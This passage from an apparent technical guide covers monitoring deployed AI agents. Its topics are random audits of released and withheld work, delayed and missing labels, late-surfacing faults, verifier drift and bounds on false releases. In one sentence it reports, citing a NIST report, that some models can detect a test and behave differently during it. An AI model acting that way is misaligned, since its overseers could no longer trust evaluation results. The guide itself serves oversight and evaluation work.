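The owner should have an expert re-examine every reported failure. Rechecking failures alone can only lower the measured failure rate, so the expert should also recheck a random sample of the candidates marked correct. The expert shouldn't know which rule released which candidate, and any correction has to apply to all the rules being compared.

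Rechecking won't reveal a mistake that the oracle and the agent share. Acharya and colleagues' oracles used the same task description and the same copied source table as the workflows they judged, so an error in either would have gone unnoticed. They conclude that zero observed wrong releases "is a count, not a guarantee".

### Missing outcomes after launch

A good test result before launch may not hold up in real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for their NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They point out that controlled tests before launch can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that some models can detect a test and may behave differently during it. They also report a lack of trusted standards for monitoring after launch. One workshop participant said that recording uncertainty in monitoring results was "underappreciated,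 in fact, ignored".

Most labels are also missing once the rule is live. Nobody learns whether a withheld candidate was right, and faults in released work may surface months later or never. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) compares this with lending, where a bank sees whether accepted borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it turned down would have. An error rate calculated only from accepted cases can be badly biased.

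Acharya and colleagues ran into a similar problem, which at first made a good risk model look poor. Their first assessment of the risk estimates omitted the decisions to accept a candidate, so 202 of 457 labelled versions had no estimate, and the average squared error was 0.083. The corrected analysis included nearly all the versions and took each estimate from the last decision before release or withholding. This reduced the average squared error to 0.0036.

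Releasing a result can also change its outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) gives the example of medicine, where a system's recommendation may change what happens to the patient. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the warning looks like a false alarm. The review also describes a project that extracted substitute labels from radiologists' written reports. Substitute labels arrive sooner but add their own errors.

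### Random audits of released and withheld work

The owner of an agent has an advantage over the bank, because a withheld patch or report still exists and the oracle can check it without anyone using it. The owner can therefore audit a random sample of both groups. In an invented month with 1,000 tasks and one candidate for each, the rule releases everything the verifier accepts:

| | Released | Withheld |
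|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 800 | 200 |
| Audited at random | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong among those audited | 4 | 30 |
| Estimated wrong in the whole group | 32 | 120 |
| Estimated right in the whole group | 768 | 80 |

The failure rate among releases is 4%. Without the audit of withheld work, the owner couldn't know that the verifier passes about 21% of wrong candidates (32 of 152) or that the rule withholds about 9% of right ones (80 of 848). These estimates are rough. At 95% confidence, the number of wrong releases could be from 9 to 79.

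Prati and de Faria show that a random audit gives unbiased results, but from a smaller sample. If the owner never audits withheld work, no statistical method can confirm an estimate for that group. Having a person redo the withheld tasks from scratch doesn't by itself show whether the agent was right, because somebody still has to compare the agent's output with the finished work.

Audits can focus on doubtful cases as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the owner audits half of the borderline releases and 5% of the others, each fault found in a borderline case counts as two, and each fault found elsewhere counts as 20.

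Targeted searches are better at finding faults than at measuring how common they are. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors use earlier results to decide where to look next, but warns that a system may still have a weakness in real use even if they find none in artificial cases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends keeping some audits random so that the results can show trends. It calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the audited work is faulty, but only a 16% chance if 1% is faulty.

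An owner who audits only a small share of releases also takes a long time to find rare faults. If 1% of releases are wrong and the owner audits 10% of all releases, it takes about 3,000 releases to have a 95% chance of auditing at least one wrong one. The wait can be longer if faults come in bursts. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, one class made up about 8% of cases but came in bursts, and 57.6% of windows of 60 cases contained none of it. If its cases had arrived independently, the figure would have been below 1%. So a month without faults may only be a gap between bursts.

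### Faults that surface late

Suppose a team releases 400 changes in a week and finds four faults by the end of that week, so the failure rate looks like 1%. If past records show that only 40% of faults surface within a week, the team should expect about ten in the end, or 2.5%. Comparing this week's 1% with last month's rate, which includes faults found later, would make the agent seem to have improved. A fair comparison counts only faults found within the same time after each release, such as seven days.

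A lack of complaints doesn't show that an output was correct. Users report a broken page but rarely confirm that a page works, so nearly all the labels that arrive unprompted are failures. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents in live use, treats its rate of confirmed bad cases as a lower bound on the true rate. It keeps inconclusive reviews and evaluator breakdowns separate, so that a broken check doesn't count as evidence of safe behaviour.

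While labels are pending, an owner can use estimates in their place. Prati and de Faria use the model's calibrated probabilities and replace each one when the real label arrives. If 200 releases are waiting for labels and their average estimated risk is 3%, they count as six expected faults. But if the calibration is wrong and the real risk is 15%, there are about 30 faults. The method also corrects only partly for delay when one kind of label arrives sooner than the other, as usually happens with released work.

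### Telling harder tasks from a weaker verifier

If the failure rate among releases rises, the tasks may have become harder, as in the first invented example, or the verifier may have become weaker. Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring measures that don't depend on the mix of cases. For a release rule, these are the shares of right and wrong candidates that the verifier passes. If both shares are steady, the tasks have changed, and the owner should set a stricter cut-off or give the agent fewer hard tasks. If the verifier is passing a larger share of wrong candidates, it needs repair. Measuring either share requires audits of withheld work.

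An overall average can also hide a high failure rate in one type of task. If 900 documentation edits fail 1% of the time and 100 live code changes fail 20% of the time, the average failure rate is 2.9%. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) argues that average-based monitoring creates false confidence in new agent systems, where most failures come from badly connected parts rather than mistakes on individual tasks.

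Regular audits also have the problem of repeated looks. Suppose the normal failure rate is 4%, and the owner audits 50 releases a week and investigates if at least six are wrong. In a normal week, the chance of a false alarm is 1.4%, but over a year the chance of at least one is 53%. And if the failure rate doubles to 8%, the audit triggers an investigation in only 21% of weeks, so the owner waits almost five weeks on average to detect the change.

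These figures assume that results are independent. Prati and de Faria found that, on a standard stream of electricity-market data, a classifier's recent error rate had nine times the variance that independent results would give, so 900 such results carry about as much information as 100 independent ones.

### How small changes weaken the guarantee

Cho and Sun calculate what happens to their limit if scores on infeasible tasks drift away from what the rule assumes. Let ε (epsilon) be the largest change in the probability of any result on a single turn. With ε at 0.02, for instance, a perfect score may be up to two percentage points more likely than the rule assumes. Let *M* be the largest number by which one score can multiply the evidence. The chance of a false release within *T* turns is then at most

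α(1 + *M*ε)<sup>*T*</sup>.

Without drift, the average multiplier on an infeasible task is at most 1. In the worst case, drift moves a probability of ε from a multiplier of zero to the largest multiplier, *M*. This raises the average to 1 + *M*ε, and the effect compounds on every turn.

The cap in Cho and Sun's experiment puts *M* at about 4. With ε at 0.02 and ten turns, the limit is 0.10 × 1.08<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.22, more than twice what the owner intended. The table gives the limit for other cases, all starting from α = 0.10.

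| Drift per turn (ε) | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.62 | No useful limit |

An owner who expects drift of 0.02 over ten turns can keep the limit at 0.10 by setting α to 0.046, which raises the evidence needed for release from 10 to about 22. This calculation is stricter than necessary for the coding experiment, where even a perfect score multiplied the evidence by only 1.56. Setting *M* to that value gives a limit of 0.14 after ten turns.

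The value of ε is hard to determine. Estimating the probability of a perfect score to within about two percentage points takes more than a thousand independent failures, and the formula needs the same bound to hold for every possible history of a run. The formula also gives no useful limit when violations are large. For example, if a wrong program keeps its perfect score, the chance of another perfect score is 100% instead of the assumed 14%, so ε is 0.86.

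### When to rebuild the rule

Some changes call for action before any fault appears. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, lists three kinds of change to monitor: changes to the agent's memory and the documents it retrieves, to the versions and data formats of its tools, and to its environment or workload. Changes to the model and the verifier also need monitoring.

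| Change | What may go wrong | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt or memory | Wrong candidates get high scores more often | Collect and label new runs, then rebuild the pool or cut-off |
| Verifier or tests | Old and new scores mean different things | Rescore saved candidates, then reset the cut-off |
| Tool version or data format | Calls fail or return misread data | Rerun a fixed set of cases before releasing anything |
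| Mix of tasks | More releases are wrong at the same cut-off | Re-estimate the share of right candidates, then reset the cut-off |

The owner can test a new verifier by rescoring saved candidates only if the agent never receives the verifier's results. If it does, the new verifier will lead the agent to write different candidates, so the owner needs to run the agent again.

The owner may not control when the model or tools change. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, so the log should record the exact version of the model and tools behind every candidate. *CARE* compares versions of its agent on a fixed set of cases, since live results could also change because customers ask different questions. A fixed set becomes less useful if the team keeps tuning against it, so new cases have to replace old ones.

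Cho and Sun's method rebuilds a rule by replacing only the pool of failures, keeping the same formula and threshold. The owner can first run the rebuilt rule in the background, recording which candidates it would release while people still make the decisions. Because the oracle can label all these candidates, this period also supplies new tasks for the final test.
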